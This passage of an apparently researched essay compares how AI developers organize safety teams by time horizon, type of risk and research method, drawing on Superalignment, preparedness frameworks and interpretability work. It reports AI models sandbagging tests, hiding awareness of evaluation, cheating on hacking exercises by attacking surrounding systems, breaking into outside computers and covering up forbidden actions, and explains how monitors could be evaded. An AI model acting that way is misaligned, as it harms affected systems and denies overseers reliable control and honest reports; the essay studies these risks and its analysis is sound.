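The best argument for dividing teams by time horizon is that everyone would otherwise spend their time on upcoming releases. According to sources Meyer cites, OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, a model it launched in May 2024. A researcher who divided her week between those tests and a four-year problem would have spent all nine days on the tests, and the same would happen at the next launch. Giving the four-year problem to different people prevents this. Lawrence and Lorsch's findings also support the design, since the successful firms in their small sample let units develop their own sense of how far ahead to look.

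A separate team can also help with recruiting. OpenAI used the launch of Superalignment to appeal to machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment, telling them it was one of the most important unsolved technical problems of the time. That is easier to advertise than a job improving a content filter. It is unclear how well the appeal worked, because most of OpenAI's previous alignment team joined Superalignment at the start and may have made up much of the 25 people there in May 2024.

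Donors may respond to the same appeal. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) notes that the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of AI safety work, said that other things being equal it preferred to work on developments that "would affect more people and more deeply". Donors' preferences matter more to nonprofit research groups than to a company that funds its own safety research.

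Finally, dividing teams by time horizon lets a company make one large pledge to one team. If OpenAI had divided its researchers by method, it would have had to split the 20% among interpretability, scalable oversight and several other groups, and few outsiders would have remembered the shares. A single figure was easy to remember and check. Without a published number, Fortune could not have reported that the team had not received its 20%.

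### Why the team is hard to defend

A four-year project at a company that sets its compute budget every quarter has to get its compute approved 16 times. Each time, Superalignment asked for chips that could also have trained or run a product. The product team could point to customers and test scores. According to a footnote in Superalignment's founding announcement, its standard of success included evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety communities that it had solved the problem. Nobody could have met that standard in the first year, and a manager had no obvious way to distinguish slow progress from none. In a later account of its approach, OpenAI acknowledged that safety is often harder to measure than capabilities such as solving mathematics problems, and therefore harder to optimize.

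The long-term team also lacks allies. Product managers have a reason to keep Safety Systems staffed, because if it stopped work, the next launch would be late or customers would soon see harmful answers. Customers would have noticed nothing for years if Superalignment had stopped, so its budget depended on leaders who cared about the problem for its own sake. By the end of 2023, the most senior of those leaders had stopped coming to work.

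The time-horizon design put the work that was easiest to postpone into one unit, where managers could cut it without delaying a release. But the design does not explain everything that happened. The attempt to fire Altman would have damaged any team that Sutskever led. Safety work on current models also seems to have been short of time, since testers had nine days for GPT-4o, so the company's priorities may have mattered more than its organization chart. Superalignment is also a single case, and a developer more committed to long-term research might have kept such a team going.

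### Is "long-term" one thing?

Researchers who study AI's effects on society had argued about these labels before OpenAI built teams around them. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, described two seemingly separate communities, one studying immediate problems such as privacy and biased algorithms and the other studying less certain ones such as AI with broad superhuman abilities. They called the perceived gap a mistake. They argued that research directions, policies and collaborations that begin with present problems could shape what happens much later, so people who worry about the distant future should take an interest in them. People who work on the present could in turn use the other group's forecasts and contingency plans.

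According to Goldman, OpenAI researchers whose main concern was future AGI developed some of the most effective ways of stopping current models from using racist language, writing malware or explaining how to make biological weapons. A strict division between short-term and long-term teams might have kept those methods out of current products.

Prunkl and Whittlestone made a more detailed objection. They found that "near-term" and "long-term" combine at least four questions:

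- Capabilities: does the work concern current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does it concern immediate effects on society or effects far in the future?
- Certainty: are the problems well understood or speculative?
- Extremity: does it cover harms of every size or only very large ones?

Each question has a range of possible answers, and answering one does not settle the others. Even careful writers switch between the questions. One cited example is a 2017 career guide by Brundage, written years before he led AGI Readiness. He defined near-term issues by date, as those society was already "grappling with", and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only or mainly when AI is much more advanced.

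The questions concern academic research, not company teams, but they are just as useful for OpenAI's 2023 arrangement. The answers below come from a rough reading of the company's own descriptions.

| Team | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Systems | Current models | Mostly immediate | Fairly well understood | Harms of all sizes |
| Preparedness | Next frontier models | Soon after such models exist | Uncertain, but the team tried to measure it | Catastrophes only |
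| Superalignment | Far beyond human ability | Possibly permanent | Speculative | Up to human extinction |

Preparedness falls between Safety Systems and Superalignment on capabilities, but is much closer to Superalignment on extremity. A moderate harm from the next generation of models, such as a new kind of fraud, would have been too small for Preparedness and too early for Safety Systems. The table also has no row for current models whose effects build up slowly. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of biased algorithms that make inequality hard to reverse, and ask what happens as data-hungry applications change people's expectations of privacy. Both cases involve long-term harm from near-term technology. When OpenAI launched Superalignment, it said people elsewhere in the company were already working on economic disruption and overreliance on AI, but it didn't name a team for either.

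Combining the four questions can also make people argue about the wrong one. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom's argument did not depend on an early date. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the disagreement was really about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. Managers who divide a safety budget by time horizon could easily have the same confused argument, with one side talking about dates and the other about the size of the harm.

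In a talk that December, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, OpenAI's Madry (2023) distinguished the three teams by who does the harm rather than by time horizon. Safety Systems dealt with bad people exploiting OpenAI's systems, Superalignment with "bad AIs doing bad things to people", and Preparedness with bad people doing bad things with AI, especially how that danger would change over time. This is closer to a division by type of risk, with Safety Systems and Preparedness both covering misuse and Superalignment covering misalignment.

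The two descriptions agreed in 2023 because nearly everyone thought of misuse as a present danger and serious misalignment as a future one. They conflict when an agent already in use breaks into a computer system without being asked to. The case belongs to Safety Systems if the teams are divided by time horizon, but to Superalignment by Madry's account. Preparedness could also claim it, because its framework tracked "model autonomy", including whether a model could copy itself out of the company's control or do AI research without human help.

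### When the future arrives early

A separate team for superintelligence makes most sense if AI will change abruptly. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment, when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It thought the best preparation was to treat weak models with more caution than they seemed to need, and for this reason it initially withheld GPT-2 in 2019. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and believes that the way to make each system safe is to learn from the one before it. On this view, the people who study today's model are also preparing for the next one, so there is much less reason to put the two jobs in different teams.

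OpenAI had partly held this view before Superalignment failed. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum, attributed much of the company's understanding of safety to the gradual release of stronger models. The Superalignment announcement also said that researchers could use existing models to study many of the problems of superintelligence. So for a while, OpenAI believed in learning from each model but still kept a separate team for the most distant ones.

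The boundary between horizons also moves whenever forecasts change. Suppose a company expects superhuman AI in ten years and gives one team every problem more than five years away. A year later, the company expects superhuman AI in three years. If the boundary is a date, the long-term team loses its main subject to the short-term team, which knows less about it. If the boundary is a level of capability, the long-term team keeps its subject but has only three years left, and it must quickly get its methods to the staff who train and release models. Its separation from those staff, which used to protect it from deadlines, now makes this harder. Google DeepMind's AGI safety researchers reached a similar point when they began working on current Gemini models.

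Shorter forecasts make long-term research easier to defend, since products will soon depend on it and its results can be tested sooner. If Superalignment had survived, it would now be in the last year of its four-year plan, and its requests for compute would probably be much harder to refuse. But the same work then also fits inside a team for current models. OpenAI created Safety Systems as such a team, and it has since taken over some of the long-term work, perhaps because future models are no longer far off. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Safety Oversight* places scalable oversight, which had been central to Superalignment's plan, within Safety Systems. Another, *Software Engineer, AI Safety*, extends the team's duties to "future AGI".

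Some problems may still not show up in any current model. OpenAI cautions that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. The clearest example is the difficulty raised in the Superalignment footnote. If a future model can detect and undermine supervision, a long record of good behaviour from models that could not do so is weak evidence of how it will behave. That would be a sudden change even if capabilities had grown smoothly. A team that learns only from released models might discover the problem after the release, so somebody has to study it beforehand, for instance by deliberately training models to evade supervision. That work needs protected time and compute, whether or not a separate team does it.

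## What happens when teams are divided by type of risk?

Madry also distinguished OpenAI's 2023 teams by who does the harm. The same distinction gives the technical argument for dividing safety work by type of risk. A developer needs different defences against a hostile user than against a model with harmful aims of its own, so it can reasonably ask different people to build them. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a plan that separates these two dangers, though the plans differ in what else they cover.

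### Who the adversary is

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sorts risks by which actor, if any, intends harm. In misuse that actor is the user, and in misalignment it is the model. The paper says a misaligned model causes harm "knowingly", in the broad sense that the reason for the harmful output lies in the model or its training, where a researcher could in principle find it. If a chatbot jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral, the reason lies outside the model, so the joke counts as a mistake rather than misalignment.

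Hacking illustrates the difference between the two adversaries. A criminal who wants a chatbot's help with an attack is outside the company and sees only the model's answers. He can rephrase his request thousands of times, but the developer can close his account or reserve its strongest model for vetted customers. A misaligned model may already be working on the company's own computers with permission to edit code. The developer can't revoke its access without losing the work it does, and the model might behave perfectly whenever it recognizes a test.

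Testers therefore need to find out different things. For misuse, they first ask whether the model could do serious harm, because if it couldn't, the developer doesn't need costly protections. OpenAI runs such tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, since a determined attacker might get past the refusals. For misalignment, testers must also learn what the model would do when nobody has asked for anything harmful. A low score on a capability test is less reassuring here, because the model might have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

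The table summarizes the defences that Google DeepMind's researchers assign to each risk. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

| | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A user | Possibly the model |
| Training | Teach the model to refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks | Use AI to help people judge the model's work, then train on those judgments, including in situations where the model is likely to fail |
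| Protection in use | Monitor users, restrict access and guard the weights against theft | Treat the model as an untrusted insider: monitor its actions, limit its permissions and confine it |
| Stress test | A red team acts as a malicious user | A red team prompts or retrains the model to attempt harm, to see whether the protections hold |

Developers can monitor for both misuse and misalignment, but they can't use the results in the same way. If monitors catch a new jailbreak, the developer can train the model to refuse it. But if the developer trains a model not to set off a misalignment monitor, the model may learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping it. The researchers therefore suggest that it may be better to keep that monitor out of training.

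The two jobs also require different information. The researchers regard misalignment as a property of the model, which staff can assess by examining the model. Staff need to know about the user and the circumstances to recognize misuse, because the same question about a software flaw could come from a thief or from the engineer fixing it. A misalignment team therefore needs close contact with the people who train models, and a misuse team needs account records and intelligence about attackers.

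The researchers depart from Thompson's rule on one point, recommending that the red team be kept separate from the staff who build protections against misuse so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots. This could support Anthropic's decision to put its Frontier Red Team in a different unit from Safeguards.

### Why Google DeepMind set two categories aside

The researchers' plan covers only severe harm, which they define as "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", so a fatal self-driving car crash would not qualify. They left out mistakes because they thought them much less likely than misuse or misalignment to do that much damage. Where attackers are a concern, defences strong enough to stop them should also stop honest mistakes. The researchers saw two main exceptions, which were that an AI system doing scientific research might invent something dangerous without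 recognizing the danger, and that armies might deploy unreliable systems for fear of falling behind their rivals.

They also argued that mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, so more capable models should make fewer of them, and that many people already work on making models more capable. That is a good reason for a safety team to concentrate on something else. But the researchers also expected mistakes to do more damage as models became agents and acted on the world directly. A company that follows their plan depends on its product engineers to manage this growing risk.

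Structural risks presented a different difficulty, because many would need new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot create alone. People might first have to decide through politics what counts as a solution. The researchers' examples range from AI companions that draw people away from human relationships to AI systems that gradually take over political and economic decisions.

The researchers warn that their four areas are "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and leave gaps. For instance, a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, in which case they would combine the defences against misuse and misalignment. They did not write their research agenda as an organization chart. A company that used it as one would have well-equipped teams for misuse and misalignment but no team responsible for mistakes or structural risks.

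### How the companies' lists differ

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals, has four main headings. Security means preventing anyone from stealing, sabotaging or manipulating the models. Safeguards means preventing dangerous use, whether by customers or inside Anthropic. Alignment means ensuring that the models don't cause harm on their own and that they follow Claude's constitution, which sets out the principles the company wants Claude to hold. Policy means offering governments a workable way to manage AI risks across the industry.

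Google DeepMind's researchers treat theft of a model's weights as part of misuse, whereas Anthropic treats security as a separate subject. Anthropic can also put some of the problems that Google DeepMind's plan left out under its policy heading.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework starts from what a model can do, not from who intends harm. It has three Tracked Categories, each with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold:

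- In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon, and Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.
- In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.
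- In AI self-improvement, a model is High if it is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of Critical is several months in which AI progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

The distinction between user and model matters again when OpenAI chooses defences. A High rating in biology requires safeguards against misuse before release. A High rating in cybersecurity requires the same safeguards, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. A High rating in self-improvement requires only security controls.

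A company that divides its teams by subject can keep its hacking experts together on a cybersecurity team, instead of splitting them between causes of harm such as misuse and misalignment, but that team then needs people who understand misalignment. Google DeepMind's safety framework divides risks by both subject and cause. It has separate sets of thresholds for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

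### What this design makes easier

The main practical advantage is that a team's findings can delay a release if a model reaches a risk threshold, a power Superalignment did not have. Before OpenAI releases a frontier model, staff test it in each tracked category and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI has committed not to release a model rated High in any category until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model rated Critical, those safeguards must also be in place during development.

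OpenAI tested this arrangement in the summer of 2026. On August 7 it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then began to require monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, and paused many Astra workloads until it could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. It also said that OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, that the safeguards were now sufficient, and that only a small group of testers would have the model's most advanced hacking abilities at first.

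Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. OpenAI evidently provided computing power for safety more readily when a model approached a threshold than it had for Superalignment.

The threshold was only part of the cause. Agents that OpenAI was testing had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in response. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development when a model reaches Critical, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In August, while the evidence was still preliminary, OpenAI slowed work on Astra but continued training on a smaller scale.

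Dividing work by risk also makes it easier to say who is responsible for each one. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the first questions would go to whoever leads the work on biology. OpenAI says each of its tracked subjects has its own leader.

A biological weapons team also knows whom to hire. Specialists in the field wrote OpenAI's tests in this area, which cover five stages of making a biological threat, from idea to release, and include details such as how to troubleshoot laboratory work. A biologist would more easily see where she fits on such a team than on one called "scalable oversight". Expertise on nuclear weapons is harder to obtain because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. OpenAI concluded that it could not fully study that danger outside a classified setting and moved it to a secondary list.

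Finally, regulators think in similar terms. METR quotes a provision of the EU's code of practice under which developers should define measurable tiers for every systemic risk they identify, including at least one the model has not reached. California requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both sets of rules, has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. An auditor can check whether a company ran the test, what the model scored and whether the safeguards were ready in time. A company with only method-based teams could supply the same evidence, but someone would first have to collect it from each team.

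Companies' frameworks can follow a familiar format without being strict. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. OpenAI once said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, but the 2025 version of its framework allows it to release a High model if it judges the safeguards sufficient. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the revision's clearer categories, while others raised concerns.

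### How the list steers funding

OpenAI has to test for each tracked risk before every major release, report the results and prepare safeguards. Cutting the staff who work on biology, a tracked risk, could therefore delay a product, which gives OpenAI a clear incentive to keep them. Someone who studies an unlisted risk has no such protection. This is an inference from how the process works, since OpenAI does not publish its teams' budgets.

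A risk must meet five criteria to become a Tracked Category. There must be a plausible path from the capability to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff must be able to measure the capability. At least one believable scenario must reach that level of harm. The harm must be one that nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

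These tests are sensible for deciding when to block a release, but using them to set a research budget would favour sudden disasters that researchers already know how to measure. A harm that builds up slowly among millions of users would probably fail the last test. A poorly understood harm would fail the measurability test until somebody funded research on it. OpenAI partly addresses this with a second list, called Research Categories, of dangers it has promised to investigate, including sandbagging, undermining safeguards and the ability to work for long periods without human direction.

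OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion as a risk, but the 2025 version left it out. The company judged that persuasion did not meet its new criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It kept a ban on using its products for political campaigning and continued to investigate influence operations. Its reasoning was fair, since no test before release could show how a model would affect an election. But persuasion no longer had a threshold that could delay a release.

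A year later the subject reappeared, as harmful manipulation, in the framework OpenAI wrote for regulators. That document also sets a lower bar for severity, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. But OpenAI described its approach to manipulation as exploratory and set out no tiers for it, though it did for the other three risks. The law put manipulation back on OpenAI's list of risks, but it does not yet have the kind of threshold that has helped other risks attract resources.

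AI companies mostly focus on the same few risks. In METR's comparison, eleven of the twelve companies covered biological or chemical weapons, while only Google DeepMind and the chipmaker NVIDIA named manipulation. None named mass unemployment. Companies borrow from each other's frameworks, and OpenAI credits Meta's framework for part of its five criteria. Borrowing spreads good practice, but it also means a risk missing from one company's list will probably be missing from several.

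### Where misuse and misalignment overlap

Hacking skill is useful to both criminals and misaligned models. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies what safety testing they require before their own staff widely use a new model. OpenAI answered that strong hacking ability makes such use a concern in itself, "not because of misuse" but because it can remove an obstacle to other dangers. A model inclined to copy itself out of the company or sabotage the company's research might fail for lack of skill, but it might succeed if it could hack well and work unaided for long periods. So the misalignment team needs the misuse team's test results early, because employees often use a model before customers do.

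OpenAI applied this reasoning to Astra, whose hacking ability could cause harm through malicious users or through misalignment. To test the defences against malicious users, staff tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. To test for misalignment, staff turned off the usual safeguards and gave each model very hard hacking exercises, with a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. Both kinds of test are needed because a model could refuse every malicious request and still break into systems on its own initiative.

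The correct response to an alarm also depends on whether the user or the model is at fault, which staff may not know yet. When OpenAI's misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the company may ask the user to review the action before the model continues. This is a good check if the model has strayed from an honest user's request, but it is useless if the user wanted the model to do something harmful. Teams that design their alarms separately could therefore make each other's jobs harder.

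In 2025 Anthropic gave part of this shared work to one group when it announced a Safeguards Research Team of ten people, who would study resistance to jailbreaks, automated red-teaming and monitoring "both for model misuse and misalignment". The team was to work closely with the wider Safeguards organization, which builds protections for deployed models and maintains the rules for users. Anthropic expected this to show the researchers quickly whether their methods worked and to help them notice early signs of misalignment. The arrangement makes sense because much of the same software can be used to monitor for both risks. It also means that Alignment Science is not the only team with some responsibility for misalignment.

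The company's roadmap contains a similar case. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". The records would help to catch a thief, a saboteur or a misaligned model. Anthropic could not fit this goal under any of its four headings, so it labelled it "cross-cutting". It expects that staff will have to coordinate "across reporting lines" to meet many of the roadmap's goals, and it hopes that publishing the goals will push them to do so.

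OpenAI later described its defences by stage of a model's life instead, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Staff contain the model during research, test its alignment and watch it closely during internal use, and protect against both misuse and misalignment once the public has access.

The two kinds of work can also conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a model that reliably does what people want will also do it for people who want something terrible. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. In the meantime, they recommend making models harder to manipulate, using control methods that limit what a model can do and, above all, good governance. If one team is judged by how faithfully a model follows instructions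 and another by how often it refuses, each can meet its target at the other's expense, so someone above both has to decide what the model should do.

### Harms without a culprit

Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed structural risk as a third category because the other two, misuse and accidents, direct attention to the last step before a harm. People who focus on misuse try to change a malicious person's motives or access, while those who focus on accidents try to make an engineer more careful or competent. When a risk is structural, changing any one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

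One of their examples concerns nuclear deterrence. Suppose AI becomes so good at analysing sensor data that a country can track its rival's hidden missiles. The rival can no longer be sure it could retaliate after a first strike, so in a crisis it may feel pressure to attack first, even if it wants only to defend itself. AI might play no part in the fighting. A misuse team reviewing the case might find that no customer broke the rules, and a misalignment team would find that the model did what its users asked.

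Different risks also call for different expertise. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that people worried about misuse sought lessons from fields such as biotechnology, while those worried about accidents turned to machine learning scientists and engineers. They wanted social scientists and historians involved as well, because those scholars study how wars and other disasters happen without anyone wanting them. Dafoe later co-authored Google DeepMind's plan, so the plan almost certainly left out structural risks on purpose.

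One reply is that such risks belong with policy staff or governments. Retraining a model cannot settle how a country should treat displaced workers, and few voters would want an AI company to decide that. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that many of these problems required shared norms and institutions. They cited the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as proof that countries can sometimes create them. Companies already divide the work this way to some extent. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) covers deepfakes and AI's effect on jobs. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for government measures that "shift incentives" so safety keeps pace with capabilities.

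This reply works well for harms that arise far from the company, but it is weaker where the developer's own decisions are part of the problem, as in a race between companies. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, and that some had made pausing depend on what competitors did.

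The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and it must announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the competitor, a condition meant to prevent a race to the bottom. But if every developer adopted the same rule, each could still weaken its safeguards in small, publicly announced steps until they were only slightly stronger than those of the least careful company. OpenAI's biologists and hacking experts could estimate the danger from any single step. Its policy staff could ask governments to stop the race, but they do not decide whether the company relaxes its safeguards.

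## What happens when teams are divided by research method?

A team built around one research method can help with many risks, but it struggles if the method works less well than hoped. For example, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic each hoped to explain neural networks in full, found this harder than expected and moved towards work that could be useful sooner.

### Why specialists work together

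One reason to group researchers by method is that they can share expensive tools. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and a single neuron often contributes to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite those activations as a mixture of a few entries from a large dictionary. They hope that each entry will match one concept a person can name. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released Gemma Scope, a free set of autoencoders that covers every layer of two of Google's open models and some layers of a larger one. They noted that the high cost of training such a set had limited research outside industry. Few teams organized by type of risk could justify building one.

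Specialists also train newcomers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme. The company's interpretability team had built the Jacobian lens, which shows what concepts a model represents partway through its computation. (A Jacobian records how much each number in a result would change if the inputs changed slightly.) The lens averaged these measurements over many positions in many texts, and noisy positions distorted the average. Kola Ayonrinde, the fellow who led the project, sorted the activations into clusters, measured each separately and in effect discarded the clusters that gave poor readings. The new version also borrows an improvement from another version of the tool, the R-lens. It detects the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, and colleagues can use it in place of the old one without changing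 anything else. If Ayonrinde had joined a team working on the risk of biological weapons instead, there might have been nobody there to check the mathematics.

Interpretability researchers can also usually publish their work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that interpretability papers are relatively unproblematic to release, whereas some research on resisting attacks could teach attackers how to get past a model's defenses. It adds that academics can improve interpretability techniques without access to the largest models. A company's interpretability team is therefore part of a wider research community. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a review with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and several nonprofits.

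Finally, one tool can help with several risks. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool from Anthropic that turns activations into sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activation.

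Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. This matters for tests of misalignment, and also for tests of biology or hacking skill, in which a model might deliberately underperform. The tool also detected traits the model had inferred about users from context, such as gender or occupation, which could help researchers studying bias.

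### Google DeepMind drops its main project

In April 2024 the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic research on how they work. In 2025 the team decided to give sparse autoencoders less priority.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain how the team reached that decision. The team could not check an autoencoder's dictionary against the true concepts inside a language model, because nobody has a list of them. It asked instead whether autoencoders could do a practical job that simpler tools could not. The job it chose was detecting whether a user wants to cause harm, including when the user tries a jailbreak.

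The simpler tool was a linear probe, a classifier that learns from labelled examples to separate two kinds of activations. The researchers thought autoencoders might do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks the detectors had not seen. Some prompts only looked dangerous, for instance because the user asked the model to repeat an alarming passage in capital letters. The model was a version of Google's Gemma 2 with nine billion weights.

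Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used one entry from the autoencoder's dictionary could not even fit the training data. With about 20 entries, it did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding information about harmful intent.

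The autoencoders had one success, in helping the team notice that its harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed those differences and acknowledges that doing so slightly favoured the linear probes, which might otherwise have learned to look for brackets.

The team did not think this experiment alone justified changing course, but other groups had similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match autoencoders at jobs such as spotting poor-quality data. Smith and colleagues concluded that autoencoders were unlikely to transform the field and that researchers had probably invested too much in them, though they still expected the tool to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in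 *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, later built an artificial test with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Yet the June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describes sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool, so specialists at two companies have interpreted similar evidence differently.

In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team went further. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda wrote with seven colleagues, announces the team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team would choose problems that matter directly for making AGI go well and that suit its skills, and would measure progress on practical test tasks. Much of the work it proposed is not mechanistic interpretability. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said his influences included Anthropic's research on whether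 Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being evaluated.

Under the new agenda, the team organizes its work more around problems than around a technique. Google did not have to dissolve the team to make this change, and the failed project still produced a useful finding. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well linear probes worked and predicted that developers could use them for monitoring that takes little compute, as Google now does against misuse. A misuse team that only needed a detector might have tried probes first and avoided years of work on autoencoders, but it might not have had anyone who knew how to build a probe.

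### Anthropic's 18-month horizon

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. It had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how those components interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It watches for misalignment that a model does not put into words and looks for the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and how they generalize from their training.

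Lindsey's reasons mostly concern current models. Safety staff have relied on reading what a model writes, including its reasoning, but this may tell them less as models do more of their thinking internally. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read activations directly could make up for some of the loss.

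The other pressure came from incidents in which Claude and other models attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic needed to find out why and explain it to the public, and interpretability researchers were a natural choice to study what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team has helped investigate several recent cybersecurity incidents, including one connected with testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body.

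According to Lindsey, methods that inspect activations directly can already help find problems that monitors of a model's writing might miss. They are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence, and a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. One reason for caution is that the training of Anthropic's natural language autoencoders directly rewards descriptions only for allowing a good reconstruction, not for being truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings from the Claude audit with independent methods. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns more broadly that many monitoring techniques are new, their limits are poorly understood, and some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

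Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, show why a full explanation of a model is so hard. Even if researchers correctly identified every concept in a model, two concepts that never occur together can appear strongly connected, because the model has to pass all its concepts through a channel too narrow to keep them apart. Turner and colleagues work at Anthropic, so the company has not abandoned basic research. But they studied a model with a single layer, and they are a long way from explaining Claude.

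Some specialists think the prospects are better than this. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks jumble unrelated concepts together. He studied InceptionV1, an image model in which almost none of the neurons in the last layer had made sense. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, and he works for Goodfire, an interpretability start-up that benefits from optimism about the field. But if he is right, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reduced their work on full explanation just as it was becoming feasible, and a team that judges every project by its value within 18 months could be slow to notice that it had become feasible.

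Organizing a team by method is therefore better at keeping people and their skills together than at keeping them working on a long-term problem. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team when the team's leaders left, while the two interpretability teams stayed together but adopted a nearer deadline.

### Scalable oversight

Companies treat scalable oversight less as a separate area. OpenAI includes it among the methods in its list of sub-teams and projects, and Anthropic's *Alignment* page places "Evaluation and oversight" inside the alignment team. The techniques have also reached products at very different speeds.

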